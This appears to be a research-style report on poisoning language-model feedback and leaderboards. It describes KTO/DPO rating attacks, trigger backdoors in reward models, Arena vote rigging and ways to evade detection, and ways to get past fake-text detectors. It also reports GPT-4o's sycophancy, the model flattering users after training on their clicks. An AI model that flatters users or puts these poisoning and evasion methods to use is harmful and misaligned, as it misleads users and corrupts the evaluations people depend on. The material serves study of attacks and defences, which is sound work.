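Hillel and colleagues describe the attacker as a single user. One account that sent 200 near-identical requests would be easy to spot, and a developer could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. Spreading the ratings over 200 Sybil accounts would get around that limit without changing the training data, because KTO does not use the rater's identity.

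The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and a log the researchers had assembled themselves. The researchers did not test a commercial pipeline, where filters might discard chats in which the user dictates the possible answers. The lowest proportion of false examples they tested was one for every 100 ordinary ones, and the proportion in a large chatbot's log could be far lower.

### Why consistent ratings add up

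The KTO loss shows how a small number of false ratings can survive among many honest ones. Hillel and colleagues write the loss for one rated answer as

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since this training began, and the baseline z measures how far the model has drifted overall. The constant β is 0.1 in these experiments, and the S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

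Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. For a thumbs-up, this makes the answer more probable, and the strength of the update is β × σ × (1 − σ). At the start, r and z are both zero, so σ is one half and the strength is at its maximum, β/4. A thumbs-down makes the answer less probable with equal strength.

A hundred thumbs-up for the same false claim push the model's weights in nearly the same direction, so their effects add up. Honest ratings of unrelated answers, such as recipes or cover letters, push the weights in other directions. Each may make the false claim very slightly more or less probable, but these side effects have no consistent sign and mostly cancel out.

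Suppose each false rating moves the model one unit towards the claim, and each honest rating moves it 0.02 units towards or away from the claim at random. A hundred false ratings then add up to 100 units, while ten thousand honest ones typically add up to 0.02 times the square root of 10,000, which is 2 units. The 0.02 is invented, but the false ratings still outweigh the honest ones as long as the honest ratings concern other subjects.

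Adding honest ratings doesn't reduce the weight of each false one. The model updates on small batches, 33 examples at a time in these experiments, so more data means more updates. A false example still has about the same weight in its own batch.

Honest ratings of the same claim would counteract the false ones. If 10,000 people had marked the false answer down, their ratings would have outweighed the hundred false ones. The effect of false feedback therefore probably depends on how many honest users in the feedback log rated answers on the attacker's subject, and for an obscure subject there may be none.

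Hillel and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis. It fits their finding that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of false examples and hardly on the amount of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues found the same for planted documents. A direct test would be to add honest ratings of the same financial questions and measure how many are needed to cancel the attack.

### Whether DPO is safer than KTO

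Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. With 200 false pairs among 2,000, the multiple-choice figure was 11%, though it is unclear whether this is the rate itself or the rise over the original model. The false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO's and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss. The multiple-choice results do not support this, since the same attack on KTO reached 51–65%. However, the gap does not prove that DPO resists false ratings better, because they kept the training settings as close as possible to KTO's, and those may not have suited DPO.

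Attackers who control whole examples have had more success against DPO. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the data was enough to plant answers the attacker chose in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text. The effect persisted through five passes over the data.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models using DPO, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned to make the models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The models did so more often after the attack, but their learned preference for the planted answers carried over only partly to what they wrote themselves. Together with the weak open-ended results from MIT, this is a reason to distrust multiple-choice tests as a measure of harm, because a model can rate a planted answer above the alternative and still write neither.

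### Earlier attacks on reward models and datasets

Before the MIT study, most research on false feedback assumed that the attacker was a paid rater or had access to the dataset. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a rater who writes prompts and labels the answers. The rater adds a secret trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, aiming to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any request containing the trigger. The researchers simulated this attack by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

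The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs containing the trigger. Altering 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, lowered this to 43%, and altering 5% lowered it to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, the model's accuracy stayed at about 74%.

The chatbot trained with this reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were false. Rando and Tramèr attribute much of this resistance to the attacker's lack of control over the answers used in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes those answers itself, and the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot produces one. An attack on a single topic, murder, succeeded at 3% but spread little to other topics. Even the 5% figure rests on the assumption that the developer reuses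 the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning and does not check the labels. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% was probably impractical for a real attacker.

Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share of false data mattered more than the count, which seems to contradict the MIT result. In their experiments, two passes over data with 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass with 5%, although the two passes trained the model on more poisoned prompts in total. But a second pass only repeats the same prompts, and they did not vary the amount of honest data. The honest data also directly counteracted this attack, since it trained the model to prefer harmless answers to the same kind of requests. The two results are compatible if honest ratings dilute false ones only when both concern the same behaviour.

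In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued that raters can typically change only the rankings, and that a strange trigger word is easy to find. Their attack, RankPoison, only reverses existing labels. The goal was to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because AI companies charge by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer and the reversal would do little damage to safety.

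The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean model did on 73.1% of test prompts. The share was 57.1% when Wang and colleagues instead picked the 5% to reverse at random from all the pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 86 with the selected reversals and to 74 with the random ones. The selected reversals also did less damage to safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random ones.

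This choice of labels gave RankPoison most of its advantage, but the attacker must be able to see the whole dataset and change any entry. An insider or intruder is more likely to have that access than a rater, who sees only their assigned pairs. Reversing 5% of a dataset this size also means changing well over 10,000 labels.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the attacker alter whole examples and compared 22 open models, mostly using DPO. In one set of tests, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of a dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a short everyday question to the prompts as a trigger. When the trigger was present, the models mentioned the planted terms more often, but the average increase across the four ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

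Model size gave no reliable protection. The rise was 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 12 points in the 13-billion-parameter version, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was more vulnerable than any of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models. The target mattered as much as the model. The same dose raised the share of the smaller Llama 2's answers that mentioned Trump by 96 percentage points, but the share that mentioned Tesla by only 4. The effect of a dose on one model and target is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and this applies equally to the MIT figures, which come mainly from Zephyr.

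### How many false preferences an attacker needs in theory

Two theoretical papers try to replace such measurements with general bounds. Both concern offline RLHF, in which the developer trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. They assume a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, with training changing only the weights. Real language models also change their features as they learn, so the bounds can indicate which factors affect the dose but not how large it would be for a commercial system.

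Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds whole examples and wants to turn the model into a particular target model. For DPO they proved that the number of false pairs, n, must satisfy, apart from rounding,

n ≥ (λ / 0.28) × (D − e)² − N

D is the distance between the starting model's weights and the target's, e is how far from the target the attacker is willing to end up, and λ is how strongly training pulls the model back towards its starting point. N is the number of honest pairs already in the dataset.

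The first term is the number of pairs, from any source, needed to move the model that far. The proof subtracts N, the number of honest pairs, because they might all favour the attacker. With λ = 1 and D − e = 20, the attacker needs at least about 1,440 false pairs if there is no honest data and about 440 if there are 1,000 honest pairs. With 2,000 honest pairs, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

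The result shows that an attack can require a large poisoned set, but only when the target is far from the starting model and the honest dataset is small. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this condition and consider it realistic, because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the original model. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour broadly. But people running a campaign to plant one false claim want a model almost identical to the original, so D is small and the formula gives little reason to expect that they would need a large poisoned set.

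Nika and colleagues also proved upper bounds, which give a number of false pairs that is enough for the attack and grow in proportion to the honest dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the dataset. An upper bound cannot show that, because a cleverer attack might succeed with fewer.

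#### Reversing labels that already exist

In 2026, Yang and colleagues analysed an attacker who can only reverse labels. They start from the fact that, in DPO, reversing a label changes the push on the model by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. Let q be the probability that the model currently assigns to a recorded choice. The honest label pushes the model towards the chosen answer with strength β × (1 − q), and the reversed label pushes it towards the other answer with strength β × q. Because these pushes are in opposite directions, reversing the label changes the push by β × (1 − q) + β × q = β.

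An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore work out the effect of each reversal in advance and look for a small set whose combined effect leads to the target. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same property in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* to design a version of DPO that limits the effect of reversed labels.

The same property gives a minimum number of reversals. Let G be the total push that the clean training data would exert on a model already at the attacker's target. The reversals have to cancel G, and each can contribute at most 2β because the size of the features is limited. The attacker therefore needs at least G/(2β) reversals, which is ten when β = 0.1 and G = 2.

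For a small change to the model, an honest pair adds to G only if its two answers differ in the features that the attacker wants to change. Thousands of pairs about other subjects therefore add almost nothing, which is consistent with the KTO loss. But an attacker who can only reverse labels gains little from a subject with no honest pairs, because it has no labels to reverse. An ordinary user who can write prompts can create the missing examples, and so is better placed to plant obscure falsehoods than an insider who can reverse every label.

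Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K reversals can succeed if the individual effects are too weak, or point in too many different directions, to cancel G. A developer could check this condition for a particular dataset and target, but an attack may be impossible even when the condition isn't met.

The experiments show that the search for labels works, but not that real datasets are vulnerable. They used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and the target was a model that a known set of label reversals would produce, so a solution always existed. That solution was 7 labels out of 50 in one test and 10 out of 401 in another. In the smaller test, both search methods found all seven labels. After retraining on the altered labels, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean version as from the target. If an attacker chose their own target, there might be no combination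 of reversals that reaches it.

### The sycophancy episode as a case without an attacker

The best evidence that user ratings can change a commercial model is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which involved no deliberate deception. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce it.

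User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought that training on users' clicks had probably amplified its model's shift towards them. If people are slightly more likely to approve of an answer that agrees with them, their ratings push the model towards agreement across conversations on unrelated topics, even if no user wants to be flattered. The effects of these ratings add up as those of a coordinated campaign would, while users' other preferences vary and partly cancel out.

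In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users' clicks may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy, since the update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and its memory of users.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users. Its A/B tests measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of signal used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure, so it was poorly suited to finding the fault.

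OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and it promised to add one. It also said it would treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a release. Those changes should make another broad shift in tone easier to catch. They would help less against a campaign that changed the model's answers to a few questions about one company, because a general test might not include those questions and most users would never notice the change.

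## Vote rigging on public model leaderboards

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) publishes its ranking and many of its past votes. Researchers can therefore replay the votes, add false ones and recalculate the ranking without affecting the live site.

### From votes to ranks

Visitors to Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and either pick one or call a tie, which counts as half a win for each. Arena puts its Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time, so one model can rank above another that voters consider almost equally good.

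Such narrow leads make the top of a ranking fragile even without cheating. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study of several platforms that rank models by votes. On most of them, removing 0.3% or less of the ratings, if they were the right ones, could change the top model.

### Recognising an unnamed model

A voter can often identify a model by asking what it is, but Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's name. Most models' answers also include only the model family, not the version.

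Simple word counts work better. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used them to identify a target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They tested 22 models on eight kinds of prompt, including everyday questions in five languages, coding tasks and mathematics. For each prompt they collected 50 answers from the target and 50 from other models, counted the words in each answer, and trained a simple classifier on four-fifths of the answers.

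On everyday English questions, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy was highest on mathematics, coding and non-English prompts. Answer length alone gave 63% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How many votes it takes

To estimate how many votes an attack needs, Huang and colleagues replayed about 1.67 million real votes on 129 models and added a simulated attacker that recognises the target model with 95% accuracy. They count votes separately from interactions, which are all the prompts the attacker sends, because the attacker votes only after recognising the target, which appears in about one battle in 65.

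| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|--|--|--|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 rigged votes, which was 0.19% of all votes but 6.6% of the number the model already had. Models with fewer votes are easier to move, which is one reason the last-placed model could climb 50 places with fewer than half as many rigged votes. The number needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching third place took seven times as many votes as reaching fourth.

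The reported count of 3,127 votes probably leaves out cases where the attacker misidentifies the target model. Huang and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models, but on Arena the target writes fewer than one answer in a hundred. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the other models' answers, it would make about 20,000 false identifications over 206,000 battles with two answers each, several times the reported number of votes.

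These mistakes would do little to hinder the attack. In another simulation, the attacker voted at random in every battle without the target, and reaching first place took 192,000 interactions instead of 206,000. But the mistakes would leave many more odd votes for a detector to find.

### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears can't use more than 98% of the battles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed how votes in those other battles can also change the target's ranking.

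The method works because Arena calculates all the scores together. Suppose the target ranks one place below a rival. If the rival meets a weak model and the attacker votes for the weak one, the rival's score falls. The target's score also shifts, since it depends on past results against both models, but usually by less. Enough such votes can put the target ahead even if it appears in none of these battles.

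Min and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker has the full record of past votes. For each battle, the attacker calculates how a vote for either model, a tie, or no vote would affect the scores, then picks the option that most improves the target model's score relative to the model just above it. In the second, the attacker needs only the public scores to estimate these effects.

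Min and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million past votes with six target models that started, on average, in 92nd place. The table gives the average number of places gained, assuming that the attacker knows which models are in each battle. They count every battle as a vote, so their vote counts correspond to interactions in the earlier study.

| Battles | Only battles with the target | Every battle, full record | Every battle, public scores |
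|--|--|--|--|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

In a separate test, the two versions raised the target by five and six places even though it never appeared. Hiding a model from suspicious users would therefore not stop them from manipulating its rank.

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. The smallest batch in their results table is 5,000 votes, which raised a model by about one place per 1,000 votes, so hundreds might be enough to gain one place in the middle of the ranking. The method achieved much less near the top. For 22 other models, many of them highly ranked, the average gain was about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth.

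Using every battle also requires recognising every model. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it correctly identified the model behind 79% of answers to prompts not used in training. The full-record version of the attack, using this classifier, raised the target model about five places on a small leaderboard with those 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The public-score version raised it about three. An attacker who waited for the target to appear raised it only about two, even with perfect recognition. The same effort would probably gain fewer places on Arena, where each model has far more votes.

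### What an attack would cost

Huang and colleagues add up the cost of an attack as follows:

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × (price per account) + N × (price per action) + (cost of the classifier)

N is the number of actions, m is the most that one account can perform, and the brackets around N / m mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. An action is a vote or an interaction, whichever the site limits.

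Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 interactions. If Arena allows 100 interactions per account and an account costs $0.25, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts, which cost $515. Huang and colleagues put the cost of the classifier at $440 at most, and sending a prompt costs almost nothing, so the total is about $955.

The $440 pays for answers to 200 prompts, at $2.20 per prompt. For each prompt, the attacker collects 50 answers from each of 30 models, at up to 512 tokens per answer. If Arena rejected all previously used prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each interaction. At $2.20 each, 206,000 interactions would cost about $453,000. Accounts would have to cost about $220 each to add as much to the attacker's costs.

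This calculation makes requiring new prompts by far the strongest defence, but it assumes that a classifier works for only one prompt. Min and colleagues built one that also works on new prompts. At Huang and colleagues' highest price, answers from 129 models to 4,000 training prompts would cost about $1,300 in total, with no further charge per interaction. Accuracy would probably be lower than with 25 models, but in Min and colleagues' tests the attack still gained four to six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles.

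A model's own developer can avoid even this cost. Huang and colleagues point out that the developer could log everything its model writes and check each answer on Arena against the log, or hide a watermark in the text. New prompts would not stop either method. Against these attackers, the price of accounts and the limit on each account matter more, and both are low in the example. An attack that used every battle and needed only 20,000 interactions would take 200 accounts, which would cost $50.

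### Testing for abnormal voters

Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from other people's. Huang and colleagues proposed a likelihood test, which works in five steps:

1. Use past votes to estimate how probable each possible vote is for an ordinary user.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all the votes that one account has cast. The result, L, is the probability that an ordinary user would vote this way.
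3. Calculate T = −2 ln L, which is larger when the votes are less probable.
4. Simulate many ordinary users with the same number of votes and calculate T for each.
5. Find the share of simulated users whose T is at least as large as the account's. If it is below 1%, flag the account.

Suppose 75% of people prefer the stronger model in every battle. An attacker who votes at random will pick the stronger model about half the time. After 20 votes, ten of them for the stronger model, the share in step 5 is 1.4%, so the test does not flag the account. After 40 votes, 20 of them for the stronger model, the share is about 0.06%, so the test flags the account. A campaign could therefore avoid detection by using more accounts and casting fewer votes with each.

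The cut-off also sets the false-alarm rate, which is about 1% if the estimates in step 1 are right. The replayed votes came from 477,322 users, so testing all of them would flag nearly 5,000 honest people. People with unusual tastes would be more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the test treats disagreement with the majority as suspicious.

#### Voting with the public ranking

The test caught attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random between other models. But Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could easily avoid detection by using the public ranking to imitate ordinary users' votes in battles without the target. Nearly all battles are of this kind, so most of the attacker's votes look normal.

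Always choosing the higher-ranked model would work even better. In the example above, an honest user who picks the higher-ranked model 15 times out of 20 has a T of about 22, while someone who picks it every time has a T of about 12. The test flags only high values, so the unnaturally consistent voter would look less suspicious than the honest one. A test that also flagged very low values would catch such a voter, but an attacker could then evade it by choosing the lower-ranked model about as often as honest users do.

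#### Publishing slightly false scores

Huang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the public scores and keeping the true ones secret. Honest visitors judge the answers they see, so on average their votes still follow the true scores. An attacker who votes according to the public ranking reproduces the errors that the noise introduced.

The defender then divides the probability of an account's votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply 40%. Each vote for B multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. Ten straight votes for B give a ratio of about 58. If both sets of probabilities are right, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more attackers.

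In the simulations, more noise made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks on the leaderboard that honest readers see. The method also conflicts with Arena's transparency policy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that anyone can audit the leaderboard. An attacker could use that data to estimate the true scores, or ignore the ranking and have a language model pick the better answer.

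### Filtering individual votes

Min and colleagues tried the likelihood test on their own attacks. It detected the full-record version at first, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes as an ordinary user would, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. The public-score version was hard to detect even without these ordinary votes.

They also tested a filter that judges individual votes instead of accounts, since an attacker may spread votes over many accounts. It discards a vote against any model whose chance of winning, based on past results, is above a set threshold. With the threshold at 90%, the two versions of the attack still raised the target model by ten and nine places. At 70%, they raised it by six and seven.

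The stricter threshold would stop less than half of the attack and would also do serious damage to honest data. If people prefer one model to another 75% of the time, a filter set at 70% throws out the 25% of honest votes that went the other way, so the preferred model appears to win every time. This would exaggerate the gaps between models and make it harder for honest votes to correct a wrong score.

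### Arena's defences

Huang and colleagues told Arena's developers about the attack in August 2024. Before the developers began working with the researchers, the site had Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users. By the time the researchers published their paper, it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes:

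- In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts. For the most common 0.5% of prompts, it keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes.
- At the same time it improved its filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity. These account for less than 4% of votes.
- In September 2025 it began to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.
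- In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently across all votes.

The filter for repeated prompts is much weaker than a rule requiring every prompt to be new. It compares hashes, so changing a single word probably makes a prompt count as a different one. Arena describes the September 2025 filter as removing arbitrary votes, which suggests it would catch random voting. The changelog doesn't explain how the filter works, so outsiders can't tell whether it would catch someone who votes in line with the public ranking.

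Other changes indirectly affect how hard vote rigging is. Arena now gives less weight to pairs of models that are compared often, so a false vote on a rarely compared pair has more influence. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles, which adds honest votes that dilute false ones. In the trial that began in March, it did this with 10% of direct-chat sessions. New models remain the easiest targets, because Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes.

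### Evidence of real manipulation

Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. One Reddit user claimed to have rigged it and profited by betting on the result. Arena's operators replied that such an attack would fail, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

People bet on the ranking, which gives them a financial motive to rig it. A page on the market-tracking site Struct, *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*, describes a market that settles on Arena's scores. It also lists a market on the next Claude Mythos model's debut score on the leaderboard, with $77,500 in trades. A bettor could recoup the cost of a $1,000 attack in such a market if enough people took the other side.

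In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) wrote in June that the maintainers of RoboArena, a related site that evaluates robots, had seen some evidence of manipulation over the previous few weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. He did not say in that announcement whether the manipulation involved false votes.

Companies can also improve their rank without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models on Arena and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a standard error of 5 points, chance alone would make the highest score about 10 points too high on average.

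The Decoder reported that the operators rejected the findings and defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the version people like best. Since September 2025, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes should remove much of the luck from the score, but not the effect of a campaign that continued after release.

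### Whether rigged votes reach training data

Arena's votes are available for training. Under the older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, companies that wanted to improve their models could request early access to battles that included their own models' answers. Under the current policy, Arena shares data with the developers of unreleased models for the same purpose. The site has also published large datasets, including one of 140,000 conversations described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. According to its FAQ, the public data includes prompts, votes and the names of the paired models.

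None of these documents shows which developers train on the votes or how much weight those developers give them. Arena promises to remove personal information before sharing data, but its policy does not mention removing suspicious votes.

A model trained on votes that promote another model would mainly learn to imitate that model's style. To plant a false claim, an attacker would instead write prompts that sometimes produce the claim and vote for whichever answer contained it, much as in the MIT experiments with thumbs-up ratings. This would be easier in one respect, because the attacker wouldn't need a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer.

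Such votes would also be harder to detect with the defences above. The likelihood test flags accounts that favour particular models, but these votes would be spread over many. If the stronger model usually won anyway, the accounts would look like those of ordinary visitors. A defender would have to examine the content of the prompts and answers, or notice that many accounts kept asking about the same thing.

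## What the text itself reveals

Every check on the text of a review, page or answer relies on fakes differing from genuine contributions in some way. Someone writing a fake might choose different words, copy from a template, write badly, or use a machine to write it. Cheap language models have made all of these differences less reliable, some more than others.

### Word patterns of deception

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested whether people who invent an experience describe it differently from people who had it. They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a glowing fake review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, and collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. A classifier that used single words and pairs of neighbouring words was 89.6% accurate on hotels outside its training data. Three students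 who read 160 of the reviews were right 53% to 62% of the time, and one of them called fewer than 12% fake.

The genuine reviews used more concrete words about the hotel, such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small". The fakes mentioned more things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations, and used "I" more often. Someone who has never seen a room has trouble describing its layout, and the paid writers may have put themselves into the story to sound credible. In earlier studies, liars had used "I" less often, so a cue that helps detect one kind of lie can point the wrong way on another. On real Yelp reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues reached only 67.8% accuracy with the same method.

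A language model can describe a bathroom without having seen one because it has trained on many genuine descriptions. The early warning came from Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*. They trained a recurrent neural network, a much weaker kind of language model than those behind today's chatbots, on 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews. They then tested its output against a classifier that used 77 features of wording and style.

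The classifier caught 58% of the fake reviews at the setting that fooled it most, and only 18% of the reviews it flagged were fake. Since 12% of all the reviews were fake, these figures imply that it also flagged about 35% of the genuine ones. Human readers caught only 16% of the machine-written reviews in the hardest version of their test. In a second survey, readers rated the fakes they had missed almost as useful as genuine reviews, at 3.15 against 3.28 out of 5.

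Yao and colleagues proposed a defence based on the frequencies of individual characters, which a small network could not reproduce accurately. They argued that a network large enough to do so would be too expensive for most attackers. That argument no longer holds, because anyone can now rent a far larger model for very little money.

### Near-duplicate text

Copying is easier to detect than lying, and most web corpora go through some form of deduplication. Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so developers often use MinHash, which condenses each document into a short list of numbers. Take two reviews:

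- A: "the blender is quiet and easy to clean"
- B: "the blender is quiet and simple to clean"

Each review contains seven pairs of neighbouring words. Five pairs appear in both, and there are nine different pairs in total. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of different pairs, here 5/9 or about 0.56.

MinHash estimates this figure without comparing the texts directly. A hash function gives each word pair an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each text. It repeats this with other hash functions. The table shows four hash functions, with their numbers simplified to ranks from 1 to 9.

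| Word pair | Appears in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| the blender | both | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| blender is | both | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| is quiet | both | 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| quiet and | both | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| to clean | both | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| and easy | A | 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| easy to | A | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| and simple | B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| simple to | B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
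| **Smallest in A** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers match for two of the four functions, which gives an estimate of 0.5. For any function, they match when the lowest-ranked of the nine pairs appears in both texts. Every pair is equally likely to rank lowest, so the chance of a match is exactly 5/9. With 200 hash functions, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.035.

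A third review, "hardly makes a sound, and washing it takes seconds", makes the same two claims but shares no word pair with A, so their similarity is zero. A language model can easily write a thousand such variants.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing each of their machine-written reviews with the genuine reviews the network had trained on. A cut-off that flagged 5% of genuine reviews caught only 4% of the fakes, which shows that the network was not copying its training data. The check did not test whether the fakes resembled one another, which matters more for finding a campaign.

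*Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) points out that duplication alone does not make a review deceptive, because a customer may well post the same honest review on several sites. Ott and colleagues also doubted that duplicates are typical of fake reviews in general. A classifier that learns from duplicates, as Jindal and Liu's did, may therefore recognise only careless campaigns.

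### Perplexity and quality filters

A filter that removes text with very high perplexity would probably catch the gibberish documents in the backdoor experiments, but it works badly on fluent fakes. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for detectors, measured perplexity with the older model GPT-2 XL and got 78 for machine-written text. Human text and text that a model had paraphrased repeatedly scored higher, up to 109. A strict cut-off would therefore remove human writing first. Removing text that is too predictable instead would catch some machine output, but an attacker could evade that filter by paraphrasing.

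Quality classifiers have the same weakness, as shown when planted comments survived Dolma 3's filters. Releasing filtering tools publicly helps open research, but Graf and colleagues assumed that attackers could also run these tools on their own text before posting it.

### Detectors of machine-written text

If a campaign's text is fluent and original, a defender might still try to tell whether a machine wrote it. People can't do this reliably with short reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults 25 genuine Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

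Language models that judged the same reviews did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the models tended to call everything genuine. The sample was small. The researchers had also told o1 to imitate the length, tone and mistakes of real reviews, but a determined attacker would do the same.

Specialised detectors do better on longer text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine of them, with each cut-off set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. Fast-DetectGPT measures how much less probable a text becomes when a few words change, and Lastde looks for patterns in how predictable successive words are. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each caught.

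| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased once | About a fifth of words replaced by synonyms |
|--|--|--|--|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |

One pass through a general paraphrasing program barely reduced the performance of the two best detectors, apparently because the program left detectable machine traces of its own. But Shill and Nandi cite another 2026 study in which a paraphraser trained to evade detection cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at the same false-alarm rate. Shill and Nandi's own results also varied more with the model that wrote the text than with any alteration, and one of their two text collections came from models as old as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Detection rates for text from current models could be quite different.

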